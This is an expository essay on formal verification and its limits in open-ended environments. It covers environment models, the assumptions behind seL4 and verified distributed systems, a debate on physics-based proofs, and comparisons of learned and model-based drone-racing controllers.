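# Formal verification in open-ended environments, and the case for learned components

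## What a formal proof says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave. Chip designers apply it to circuits, and software engineers apply it to communication protocols, device drivers, compilers and parts of operating systems. Testing checks a system only on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try.

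*seL4*, a 2009 paper on a verified operating-system kernel, illustrates the difference with a code fragment that takes two integers and computes z = x/y if x is less than y, and z = y/x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take both branches without error. With x = 0 and y = −1, the program divides by zero. Any competent tester would find that case in a fragment this short, but no tester can be sure of finding every such case in ten thousand lines.

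Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure as one with three inputs. S is a model of the system. E is a model of the environment, meaning a mathematical description of everything outside the system that the proof takes into account. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the specification, a precise statement of the property to prove. The verifier, usually a program, answers yes or no. With a no it normally supplies a counterexample, a step-by-step run of S in E that violates Φ, and some tools back a yes with a proof that others can check. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the claim with the logician's sign for "satisfies". In the letters above it reads:

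E, S ⊨ Φ

A formal proof shows that every run of the system S that the environment model E permits has the property Φ. If the real environment does something that E excludes, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it gives no information about whether the system will cope or fail.

Engineers often make E an over-approximation, a model that allows every real behaviour and also some that cannot occur, so that they don't leave out anything real. If all runs in the model are safe, then all real runs are safe, because the model includes them. However, the verifier may raise a false alarm by returning a counterexample that depends on something impossible. And if E allows too much, it will include behaviour under which no system can satisfy Φ, so Φ becomes unprovable.

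Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a clear case of an E that was too narrow. Chapar is a verified database spread over several servers, and its specification requires that no user ever see an effect without its cause. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. In the researchers' test, one user stored the value "NA" under a name and then replaced it with "Request". A second user read the request and stored "Reply" under another name. The network then delivered the first packet again and a server reapplied it, so a third user read "Reply" followed by "NA", as if the request had never existed. When a single packet was lost, users of the server it was meant for never saw that update.

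### Covering every case without listing them

The main tool for checking every run of a system, including runs that go on forever, is the invariant, a property that every step preserves. If an invariant holds at the start, it holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on.

Cache coherence protocols are a good example. Each processor core keeps private copies of the data it is using, and the cores exchange messages to keep those copies consistent. Φ might require that while one core has permission to write to a memory location, no other core holds a readable copy of it. E allows any core to request a read or write at any time.

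Model checking finds the answer by automatic search. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture on the method they invented, describe the system as a finite graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are steps. The checker can begin with the set of bad states, here those in which one core can write while another holds a copy. It adds every state from which one step leads into the set, and repeats until there are no more to add. If the starting state is not in the finished set, no run of any length can reach a violation. The states outside the set form an invariant, because no step leads from them into it. If the starting state is in the set, the chain of steps from it to a bad state is the counterexample. The obstacle is the number of states. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so twenty components with ten states each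 can already give 10²⁰. Since the late 1980s checkers have handled such numbers by storing a compact logical formula that describes a set of states instead of listing its members. Clarke and colleagues report that this took the method past 10²⁰ states, and that later refinements took it past 10¹²⁰. For larger or infinite systems the checker merges states that differ only in detail, which produces an over-approximation of the system. It then refines the merged model whenever a counterexample is one the real system cannot produce.

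Theorem proving has no need of a finite graph. A person proposes an invariant I and proves three statements about it, usually with a program that checks each line:

- I holds in every starting state.
- If I holds in a state, it holds after any step that S or E can take from there.
- Wherever I holds, Φ holds.

The argument does not depend on the number of cores, so it covers a processor with four or four thousand. The hard part is finding I, because Φ itself is often too weak. Suppose one core holds write permission while a message granting the same permission to another core is in transit. Φ is true at that instant but false one step later. The prover therefore needs a stronger invariant that also counts permissions and copies in transit, and must show that each rule of the protocol preserves it. Such an invariant acts as a certificate, because it is easy to check once found and a successful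 check establishes the property.

The second of those statements depends on the environment model, because it covers only the steps that E permits. Nobody has checked whether a step outside E preserves the invariant, and in Chapar's case the second delivery of an old packet was such a step.

### Why kernels, compilers and caches suit the method

Seshia and colleagues point out that in the traditional successes of verification, the interface between the system and its environment is well defined. It is narrow, and people designed it. A cache, for example, receives reads, writes and protocol messages that its designers specified. Sifakis, in his part of the Turing lecture, adds that engineers can generate exact finite models of a circuit's logic from the design files, and he thinks this probably explains why model checking succeeded so quickly in hardware.

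A compiler, which translates a program into machine code, has an equally artificial environment. Its input is text in a language that a committee has defined. The 1999 standard for the language C lists the cases in which a program has no defined meaning, and *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 of them. Yang and colleagues generated random programs that avoided all 191, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found wrong output only from parts that the proof left out. seL4's developers, in an account of their own proofs, quote a later passage in which Yang and colleagues say that about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong output from the version of CompCert then under development. This is unusually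 direct evidence that proofs remove bugs. Yang and colleagues caution, however, that a verified compiler is only as good as its specification of the two languages it translates between, and that people can get such specifications wrong.

The kernel seL4 is the most instructive of these cases. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, so a single error can damage any part of the system. The version in the *seL4* paper had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. Its developers proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to this kernel. In the first of its two stages, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants. In the second, the developers found 160 bugs,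 of which testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16.

For E, the developers had to describe the programs that would run on top of the kernel. Their model lets a user program change any memory it is allowed to write to, in any way, and call the kernel at any time, so they did not need to predict what programs would do. The proof therefore holds for well-behaved, faulty and malicious programs alike. This over-approximation works because the processor gives a user program only a few ways to affect the kernel, and the developers could list them all.

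### What the proof takes for granted about the hardware

The hardware is also part of the environment, and the developers had to make assumptions about it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The developers assume that the processor works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its rated operating conditions. They also assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, as is the management of the caches and of the table the processor uses to look up memory addresses. They assume that roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the kernel in a proper initial state, and that no device writes directly to memory unless someone has verified its driver. The proof does not cover memory errors caused by cosmic rays flipping bits.

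The developers know that one assumption on the list is false. The proof that secrets do not leak from one program to another assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The model leaves out timing, even though a program can sometimes learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but only for the channels in the model.

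seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009, over more than fifteen years of testing and deployment. In the same period they found small defects in every class of code that the proof did not cover, including the start-up code and the places where it relied on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is the developers' own record, but outsiders found a similar pattern in other systems. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on three verified distributed systems, including Chapar, and searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols. They found none, but they did find 16 bugs, all in the specification, the verification tools or the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but their bugs, like seL4's,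 were in parts that the proofs assumed to be correct or did not cover.

Software developers can usually apply this remedy. A network can lose, duplicate, delay or reorder a packet, and do little else, so a developer who overlooked duplication can add it to E and repair the system.

### Controllers, and the argument for learned components

A controller is the part of a system that reads measurements and chooses the next action. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches a boiler on or off. The controller and its environment form a closed loop because each responds to the other. The boiler warms the room, and the warmer room changes the next reading. In Wing's account, a control system's environment model closes this loop.

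That makes E harder to write than it was for the kernel. seL4's developers could allow user programs to do anything, because the hardware keeps those programs away from the kernel's memory. But nobody can prove anything useful about a thermostat if the room's temperature can change arbitrarily, so E has to contain some physics, such as how fast the room warms and how much heat escapes through an open window. Each of these is an assumption about a world that nobody designed. Even a man-made environment can take a lot of work to model when physical quantities matter. According to *Sciduction* (2012), an engineer who wants to prove bounds on a program's running time or power use may need several months to model a relatively simple microcontroller.

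An open-ended environment is a setting whose relevant variables and behaviours cannot all be listed in advance, a city street being the usual example. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or experience, usually a neural network, where an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The case for using learned components in open-ended environments, and for trusting the result, joins three claims:

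1. Nobody can write a complete model of such an environment.
2. A system needs learned components in order to perform well there.
3. Engineers can nevertheless hold those components inside an assured envelope, a set of states or actions that the whole system provably never leaves, whatever the learned part proposes.

People often treat these as one, but they need separate evidence. Verification specialists are in fair agreement about the environment model. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists a robot's interaction with an unstructured environment among the field's most prominent challenges, and *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) says that a faithful and sufficiently precise model may be impossible to provide in some settings.

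An incomplete model of the environment is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning to help, so whether it helps in driving or robotics has to be measured. A thermostat performs well without learning in a house that nobody has modelled completely. The rules of Go fit on a page and every legal reply to a move is easy to list, yet AlphaGo, the first program to beat the best human player, relied on neural networks.

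The envelope has a precedent in seL4, whose proof assumes almost nothing about the programs it encloses. The robotics survey describes a similar arrangement for machines, in which a decision module switches between a complex controller and a simpler, verified one. But a proof about an envelope also needs its own E. For a car, this includes assumptions about brakes, road surfaces and other drivers. If no complete model of the street exists, the third claim fails unless keeping a car safe takes a much smaller model than driving it well.

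## Why no model of the real world is complete

Engineers who call a city street impossible to model may have any of four difficulties in mind. The street can be in too many states. It contains variables that nobody has thought to name. Other people use it, and they react to what the car does. Engineers know some quantities in the equations, such as the grip of the tyres, only within bounds. These difficulties have different remedies, though they are easily confused under the word "complexity", and the number of states is the least serious.

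### Too many states

If a junction contains 20 objects, such as cars, cyclists, signals and parked vans, and each can be in any of 50 conditions, there are 50²⁰ possible scenes, or about 10³⁴. A program that examined a billion scenes a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to examine them all.

The count is only decisive if the program has to visit the scenes one at a time. Model checkers avoid this by working with whole sets of states, and a theorem prover can handle a set with no end at all. Consider a car that heads for a stationary obstacle at speed v, with brakes that slow it by at least b. Its distance from the obstacle is s. Speed and distance vary continuously, so the car has infinitely many possible states. Now look at the quantity

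s − v²/(2b)

While the car brakes at exactly b, the distance s and the term v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so the difference s − v²/(2b) stays the same. If the car brakes harder than b, the term shrinks faster than the distance and the difference grows. So if the difference is zero or more when braking begins, it is still zero or more when the car stops. By then v is zero, so s cannot be negative, which means the car has not hit anything. This proof covers all speeds, distances and rates of braking from b upwards.

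*Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher, 2018) mentions KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software steps with continuous motion, which researchers have used to verify how robotic vehicles navigate. It also warns that such methods require a lot of computation. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) points out that no algorithm can decide for every system whether it can reach an unsafe state, but that limit exists in closed worlds too. A large number of states can make a proof computationally demanding or even impractical, but that doesn't show that the street has no adequate model.

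### Variables nobody has named

A formula can cover infinitely many values of a variable, but someone has to include that variable first. Seshia and colleagues argue that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables precisely, let alone model their behavior. Nobody knows beforehand how many people and vehicles will be present, or which ones.

Relevant variables can be very odd. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a software toolkit that searches simulated scenes for ones where a system fails. In one test, a self-driving car had to steer round a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the self-driving car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search revealed that the network missed the cones if the broken-down car behind them was orange. The self-driving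 car then changed lanes too late and crashed into the broken-down car.

The search found this fault only because the researchers had let it vary the colour of the broken-down car. It could also vary the positions and orientations of the objects, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. If the broken-down car had always been grey, no amount of searching would have exposed the fault. Testing therefore shares this weakness with proof. Elimelech and colleagues note that any automatic search for failures needs some finite description of the inputs. Their method starts from descriptions of whole environments, while older methods start from simple signals such as the position of the car in front. This allows much richer scenes, but the search still cannot vary a property that the description leaves out.

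A proof can still hold when its model leaves out a variable. Wet leaves, spilled diesel and loose gravel all lengthen a car's stopping distance, but the braking argument covers them all without naming them, provided that the car still slows at a rate of at least b. seL4's developers similarly modeled user programs as able to do anything the processor permits. An omitted variable causes problems when it affects something the model treats as fixed or correct. If the model assumes that the car knows its distance from the cones perfectly, it rules out any error an orange car might cause in that distance. Such models are common. Farrell and colleagues describe approaches that replace sensor data with true-or-false statements about the surroundings, which leaves open whether the sensors are right. When the sensor is a neural network, nobody even has a precise statement of what "right" would mean.

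### How assumptions fail in a world that people built

The study by Fonseca and colleagues shows how easily such gaps arise even in artificial environments. The three verified systems they examined, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers read the code and documentation and wrote test cases. They also ran the software on top of a tool that reordered and duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors, all of which the operating system permits.

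Eleven of the 16 bugs found were in the thin layer between the verified code and the operating system. In each case, something in that layer did not behave as the proof assumed. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications, although IronFleet's developers did not accept one of the specification bugs as a bug.

Some of the false assumptions concerned facts that a careful reader could have looked up. For example, Verdi's programmers assumed that the operating system would always deliver a client's request in one piece, and the server crashed when it received only part of one. Other false assumptions were harder to foresee. To list the entries a server missed while it was offline, Verdi uses a function that calls itself once for each entry, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. The function came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory.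 When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack and crashed the other server that was helping it catch up. In Chapar, when a server tried and failed to send an oversized message, the first part of the message stayed in a buffer inside a programming library. The library could join this fragment to a later message, causing other servers to store data no user had sent. The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour.

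Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems of the same general kind. In a sample of 555 bugs, 12 concerned the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which suggests that the proofs prevented them.

These findings don't measure how often a model of a street would fail. But a server's surroundings come with manuals and source code, and the researchers built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16. If specialists overlook a memory limit there, people who model a junction would very likely overlook something too.

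### Other people, who react

Unlike the road surface, other road users respond to the car. If the car leaves a long gap ahead, another driver may pull into the gap. A pedestrian who has learned that a certain make of car always stops may step out more readily in front of one. The environment's behavior therefore depends partly on the controller, so records of how people behaved around one controller may mislead engineers about how people will behave around the next.

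A proof is still possible when the environment contains agents that react. Farrell and colleagues cite a verification of the procedures a driverless car uses to join and leave a platoon, which is a convoy of vehicles. The other vehicles in the platoon follow procedures that engineers wrote, so a modeller can copy those into E. Human drivers follow no written procedure, and Farrell and colleagues judge that verifying human behaviour is largely beyond current methods.

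Modellers can allow a person several possible actions at each moment, perhaps with a probability for each, or fit a model to records of what people did. Seshia and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. Its accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on which features of the situation the designer included, so the problem of unnamed variables arises again. Some of these researchers had volunteers drive in simulators and fitted models to the results. They report that such models are useful for verification, but that guarantees about the accuracy of the predictions are still missing.

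A reconstruction of a real accident by Dreossi and colleagues shows how much a modeller may have to assume. In March 2017, in Tempe, Arizona, a human driver turning left hit an autonomous car going straight through a junction. Two lanes of stopped traffic hid each car from the other until just before the impact. The researchers varied the starting positions in simulation to find how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the autonomous car for it to brake in time. In their simulation, the turning car tried to follow an ideal left turn computed from map data. The resulting warning time is therefore right for a driver who turns that way, but a driver who hesitates or creeps forward to see past the stopped traffic would need a separate calculation.

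### Quantities known only within bounds

Engineers seldom know a variable's exact value, even when they have identified the variable and its value doesn't depend on how people react. Dreossi and colleagues trained a neural network over 100,000 attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then varied the pole's mass and length and the cart's starting position and rotation. The controller failed in 38 of the 1,000 settings they tried. They used the controller's training score to guide the search for failures, so 3.8% doesn't estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use. But the result shows that a controller can seem sound and still fail at some values it may encounter.

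Bounds are a good remedy here, since a proof can cover every value between two limits, but somebody has to decide how wide the bounds are. Seshia and colleagues similarly say that a model should include the uncertainty of anything estimated from data, and that the verifier should take it into account.

### The modeller's dilemma

Engineers face a dilemma in deciding how much behaviour a model should include, including when they model people or try to cover causes they cannot name. A narrow model leaves real behaviour out of the proof, while a model wide enough to include all of it produces false alarms. Seshia and colleagues expect so many false alarms in city traffic that verification would be useless in practice. If engineers instead design the controller to be safe against everything in the wide model, the car will barely move.

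The stopping distance of a car puts numbers on this. Let t be the reaction time, the delay before the brakes act. A car at speed v that then slows by b stops within

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

The first term is the distance the car travels before it begins to brake, and the second is the braking distance from the proof above. For example, the car might be moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second.

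| Braking assumed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (dry road) | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | 26.25 m |
| 2 m/s² (ice) | 7.5 m | 56.25 m | 63.75 m |

Suppose that engineers assume a car can brake at 6 m/s² and prove that, travelling at 15 m/s, it never hits a stationary obstacle if it always keeps 26.25 metres clear ahead. The proof does not apply on ice, where the car might brake at only 2 m/s². It would have 18.75 metres left when the brakes begin to act, and would hit the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 2 × 18.75), which is about 12.2 m/s or 44 km/h.

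If they assume 2 m/s² instead, the proof holds on both ice and dry roads, but the car has to keep 63.75 metres clear even on a dry road. If every car in a lane kept that gap at that speed, and each was five metres long, about 785 cars an hour could pass, compared with about 1,730 with the shorter gap. Where parked vans cut the car's view to 26.25 metres, it would have to slow to 9.3 m/s, or about 33 km/h. Even 2 m/s² may be too optimistic. On a surface that allows only 1 m/s², the car needs 120 metres.

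Pedestrians are harder to model. If the model allows anyone on the pavement to step out one metre in front of the car at any moment, the car must always be able to stop within a metre. Even on a dry road, that limits it to about 1.6 m/s, roughly walking pace. A model in which pedestrians always wait for the signal permits normal driving, but the proof no longer applies once someone doesn't wait.

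A modeller can also choose an approach between the two extremes. One option is to give ice a probability, so that the verifier reports a bound on the risk of a crash instead of a yes or no. But that probability is also known only within bounds, and a figure for winters in one city will be wrong for another. Seshia and colleagues point to models that replace the single probability used in older models with a range, which helps if the range is right. The car could also estimate the road's grip as it drives and keep the long gap only where necessary. Seshia and colleagues favour assumptions that a system can check in this way while it runs.

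In practice, researchers have often chosen the narrow model. In 2018, Farrell and colleagues found that formal models of robots often ignore the environment, or assume that it is static and known before the robot starts work. When modellers try to make these models more realistic, the models often become too large to verify. In 2024, Elimelech and colleagues described similar limits in software that builds controllers together with a guarantee. The software usually fails to scale beyond simple scenarios, and the guarantee holds only relative to an assumed and often simplified model.

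### Whether physics can supply the missing model

In 2024 Andrew Dickson and Steve Omohundro argued over whether science could fill these gaps. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed mathematical proof as the way to keep very powerful AI under control. Their examples included drones and machines that assemble DNA to order. Dickson thought that proofs about such systems would not be possible in the near term.

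Dickson argued that a proof works on symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules in that form. A prover would also need the initial conditions, meaning the state of the relevant part of the world at the start. His main example was a proof that a DNA machine cannot make a harmful virus. He thought that precisely predicting what a new virus will do to a person requires simulating the virus and the body together over years. In 2022, however, the state of the art was a simulation by University of Illinois researchers of 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The initial conditions are just as hard to get. A team at Google had spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concluded that proofs about the physical world would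 at best concern rough approximations of it over short periods.

Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws are known for everything in ordinary experience. They hold up to energies of at least 10¹¹ electronvolts, he said, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. On top of them engineers have built layers of simpler models, for circuits or bridges or gears, and they know where each one applies. He also denied that a proof needs a simulation, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. Let m be the mass of the weight, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. If the spring is the only thing that acts on the weight, the energy

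W = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The weight can therefore never get further from the resting point than √(2W/k), however long it swings. To use this result an engineer does not need the exact starting position and speed, only an upper limit on the energy.

This is a good answer to the claim that a proof needs a full simulation from complete data. But the same example shows that the laws of physics do not specify which forces will act on the weight. If another force F acts on it, the energy changes at the rate F·v. Friction always opposes the motion, so it can only reduce the energy, and the limit still holds even though the model omits friction. A child who pushes the weight in time with its swing will eventually send it past the limit. The push is consistent with the laws of physics, but the equation did not include it.

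The same difficulty came up when Omohundro cited the container ship that lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. One participant answered that nobody could prove from basic physics that a ship will keep its power. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but no level of detail in between is obviously the right one. Omohundro accepted that engineers cannot prevent physical failures in general, but said they can bound the probability of failure and limit the damage. He had himself mentioned Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Chip designers' usual model of memory leaves out such flips, because it assumes that a cell holds its value until something writes to it.

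Omohundro's strongest point was that engineers can choose what to prove and design the system to suit. Nobody has to work out which DNA sequences are harmful if a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority. Proving that the machine makes only signed sequences requires a model of the machine, its cryptography and its protection against tampering, but not of the human body. The authority must still judge whether the sequences it signs are harmless, and the proof does not cover that judgement. Dickson also objected that a buyer would have no easy way to confirm that their machine matches the one modelled in the proof.

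Dickson therefore makes a strong case that nobody will soon prove claims about harm that depends on how a whole body works. His argument is much weaker against narrow claims about a machine designed to be verified. Omohundro shows that such claims can be useful, but not that there is one for every danger. A rule of refusal suits a DNA machine, which does no damage while idle, but not a car on a motorway, where stopping is also dangerous. Omohundro himself listed how autonomous vehicles should navigate cities among the problems that formal methods might someday help with, and said that he was not proposing to start there.

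## What learned components add

The case for learned components is strongest in perception, such as recognizing what is in front of a car, because nobody knows how to write a program for this by hand. For control, which means choosing actions such as braking or steering, engineers have formulas, and the advantage of learning is smaller and harder to interpret.

### Perception has no formula

Suppose an engineer wants a program that detects whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. The program receives the image as a grid of numbers, which has 442,368 values for a 384 by 384 pixel image with three colour values per pixel. Nobody has a formula that identifies which of the possible grids show a pedestrian.

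Nobody has found a simple condition for whether an image shows a pedestrian. If there were one, the number of possible images wouldn't be an obstacle, since the braking proof covered infinitely many cases with a single inequality. A rule that requires a head, two arms and two legs will miss someone in a long coat or half hidden by a parked van, and it will classify a shop-window dummy as a pedestrian. A programmer can add a rule for each exception, but the new rules have exceptions too.

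A neural network doesn't need such a rule. It is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights. People label example images, and a training program changes the weights step by step until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. The labellers can recognise a pedestrian without being able to say how.

The missing formula is also a problem for the verifier, which needs a specification Φ. It is easy to say that the program should answer yes exactly when a person on foot is in view. But that requirement describes the street, and the network receives pixels, so a property of the network has to relate pixels to answers. To connect the two, an engineer would need a model of every image that each street scene could produce, including variations in clothing, weather, light and dirt on the lens. Even that model would not determine the right answer for every image, because different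 scenes can produce the same one. A man standing in front of a bus may look exactly like a life-size photograph of him on its side.

The labelled examples cannot replace Φ, since they cover only the images that people labelled. Engineers can instead write a specification for the whole car, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian". That avoids defining a pedestrian in pixels, but the proof still needs an environment model that assumes limits on how often and in what way the network will be wrong.

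Engineers use learning even for objects that are much easier to describe. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a racing drone that navigates with one camera and motion sensors. It flies through square gates of known size, using a stored map of their positions. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. The researchers trained it on real photographs they had labelled and on a larger number of synthetic images, made by pasting gates onto pictures of places such as warehouses and car parks. People wrote the rules for the remaining steps. One program finds the edges of the gate and extends them until they cross at the corners. Standard geometry then gives the drone's position from the corners and the map.

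Because the gates have a known shape and place, the researchers can check the network in a way that isn't possible for pedestrians. They use the drone's estimated position to calculate which pixels a gate should cover, and compare these with the pixels the network marked. Other hand-written rules reject corners that fit neither the map nor the drone's recent motion. These checks helped in ten flights where electrical interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted. In the flight with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through one gate before crashing into the next.

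### A race between learned and model-based controllers

Engineers can often write down a system's equations of motion and compute good control actions from them, an approach called model-based control. The usual learned alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts a neural network to increase the total reward.

Drone racing is a good test because small errors in the equations matter at high speed. The most common equations assume that a propeller's thrust is proportional to the square of its rotation speed, and they ignore air resistance on the drone's body. *Autonomous Drone Racing*, a survey by Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues (2023), reports that these assumptions quickly become inaccurate at racing speeds, where the airflow from each propeller also disturbs the other propellers and the body. Fully simulating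 the air would take too much computation to be practical. Adding a correction learned from flight data makes the physical equations more accurate, so learning can also help without replacing the controller.

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared two model-based controllers for racing drones with a learned one. The first, trajectory tracking, followed a plan for the fastest possible flight, which took hours to compute beforehand and specified where the drone should be at every instant. During the flight, the controller repeatedly used equations of the drone's motion to predict its path a short way ahead, and chose the commands that would keep it closest to the plan. The second, contouring control, followed a path without a timetable and chose its speed along the way. The third was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

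All three controllers relied on the same simple equations. The researchers tested them first in a simulator that used those equations, then in one with a more realistic model of the propellers, and finally on a real drone. In each simulator, they started every controller from 50 random positions and added a 40-millisecond delay. In the simple simulator, they also randomly varied thrust and drag. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

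| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no lap time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no lap time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps in the simple simulator, but it did not always finish. Its plan used all the power the motors could deliver, which left none to correct errors. On the real drone, it crashed immediately after launch.

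The method that scored zero had succeeded every time when an earlier team flew it on a real drone with a lower thrust limit, completing the lap in 6.12 seconds. Another team had averaged 5.8 seconds with contouring control after an expert tuned it at the track. So the model-based controllers could fly reliably if engineers gave up some speed. The learned controller's average lap was about 13% shorter than the thrust-limited tracker's, but it failed in 15% of its real flights. An operator who mainly wanted to avoid crashes would have had good reason to choose the tracker.

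Song and colleagues later trained a controller for a more powerful drone. It completed all 15 test laps on one course and beat three champion human pilots on another. Thirty-six cameras around the hall gave the controller its position 400 times a second, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots.

This experiment is sometimes relevant to the supposed trade-off between verified and learned controllers, but it did not test that trade-off directly, because none of the controllers came with a proof of safety. The course was also a closed setting, with fixed gates in an empty hall, so the result does not show whether learning performs better in an environment that nobody can model.

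### The objective mattered more than the learning

Song and colleagues also investigated why the learned controller won. To test whether reinforcement learning is simply better at finding good commands, they trained a network to follow the same planned flight as the model-based controller, with the same penalty for deviating from it. The network followed the plan less closely than the model-based controller did, and both performed poorly in the realistic simulator.

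They then used reinforcement learning with two different objectives. One network learned to follow the plan, and the other learned to make progress towards the next gate. At each step, the second network received the reward

r = (previous distance to the gate) − (current distance) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation)

A drone that moved from 10 metres to 9.6 metres away from the gate earned 0.4 points, minus a small penalty for rotating. It also lost 10 points for a collision and gained 10 for finishing. In the realistic simulator, the network that followed the plan failed, while the network rewarded for progress passed through every gate.

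When something pushes the drone off course, a tracker steers towards its planned position for that moment, even if the motors lack the power to reach it, whereas a controller rewarded for progress can head for the gate from wherever it is. Song and colleagues attributed reinforcement learning's win to its better objective rather than to better optimisation.

Ordinary model-based controllers could not use this objective. Their solvers improve a plan by calculating how a small change in each command would affect the score. This requires the score to change smoothly, but the progress score jumps when the drone passes a gate and the next one becomes the target.

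Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, found a way round this without training a network. Their controller generates thousands of random variations of its current sequence of commands and uses the equations of motion to predict where each would take the drone. It then averages the variations, weighting those with good scores far more heavily, and carries out only the first command before starting again. The method can handle jumps in the score because it only has to calculate scores. The researchers still had to add a rule for deciding when the drone had passed a gate, and a penalty for straying too far from the gate's centre.

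In simulation, their controller took 2.5% to 4.1% longer than a computed time-optimal flight on three tracks. They also flew it on a real drone round a small circular track, with all the computation on board. It took 6.56 seconds, compared with 6.33 for the computed optimum. A conventional contouring controller took 5.84 seconds, although it passed the gates less accurately. The computed optimum was therefore not a true lower limit, probably because a drone that cuts past the gates' centres flies a shorter distance.

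This shows that a model-based controller can fly well on hardware using the better objective. However, Zhao and colleagues did not fly a learned controller for comparison, and they report no success rates. Their drone could produce thrust of only three times its weight, compared with twelve times for Song and colleagues' drone. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the new controller would tolerate errors in its equations as well as the learned one did.

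Learned controllers still have the practical advantage of needing less computation during flight. With the settings used in the real flights, Zhao and colleagues' controller had to predict the results of 2,048 command sequences for every decision, 50 times a second. A trained network only has to evaluate one formula, because most of the computation was done during training. But a model-based controller can take a new track as input, whereas a network trained for one track may need retraining. The model-based controller is not easy to verify, even though it relies on equations, because each decision depends on thousands of random samples.

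Rewarding progress also has limits. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, placed obstacles so that a drone had to move away from the next gate to reach it. Networks trained alone with a progress reward succeeded in 98% to 100% of simulated runs without obstacles, but in none with them. The researchers then trained pairs of networks against each other, and rewarded them mainly for passing gates and for being ahead when they did. These networks learned to avoid the obstacles, and to overtake and block their opponents. They won about 91% of their simulated races on average.

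The results on real drones were more mixed. The competitive network raced three times against a type of opponent it had not trained against, and every race ended in a draw because of crashes, though the network had a clear lead in two. The opponent flew badly and erratically, which put the network in situations it had not met before. Human drivers cause the same problem for a written model.

### Training still requires a simulator

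The drone in *MonoRace* won the main time trial at an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, and a knockout tournament against human pilots. No outside cameras measured its position. Its control network had only three layers of 64 units each, or about 10,000 weights, and sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. These wins don't establish whether properties of a network this small can be proved.

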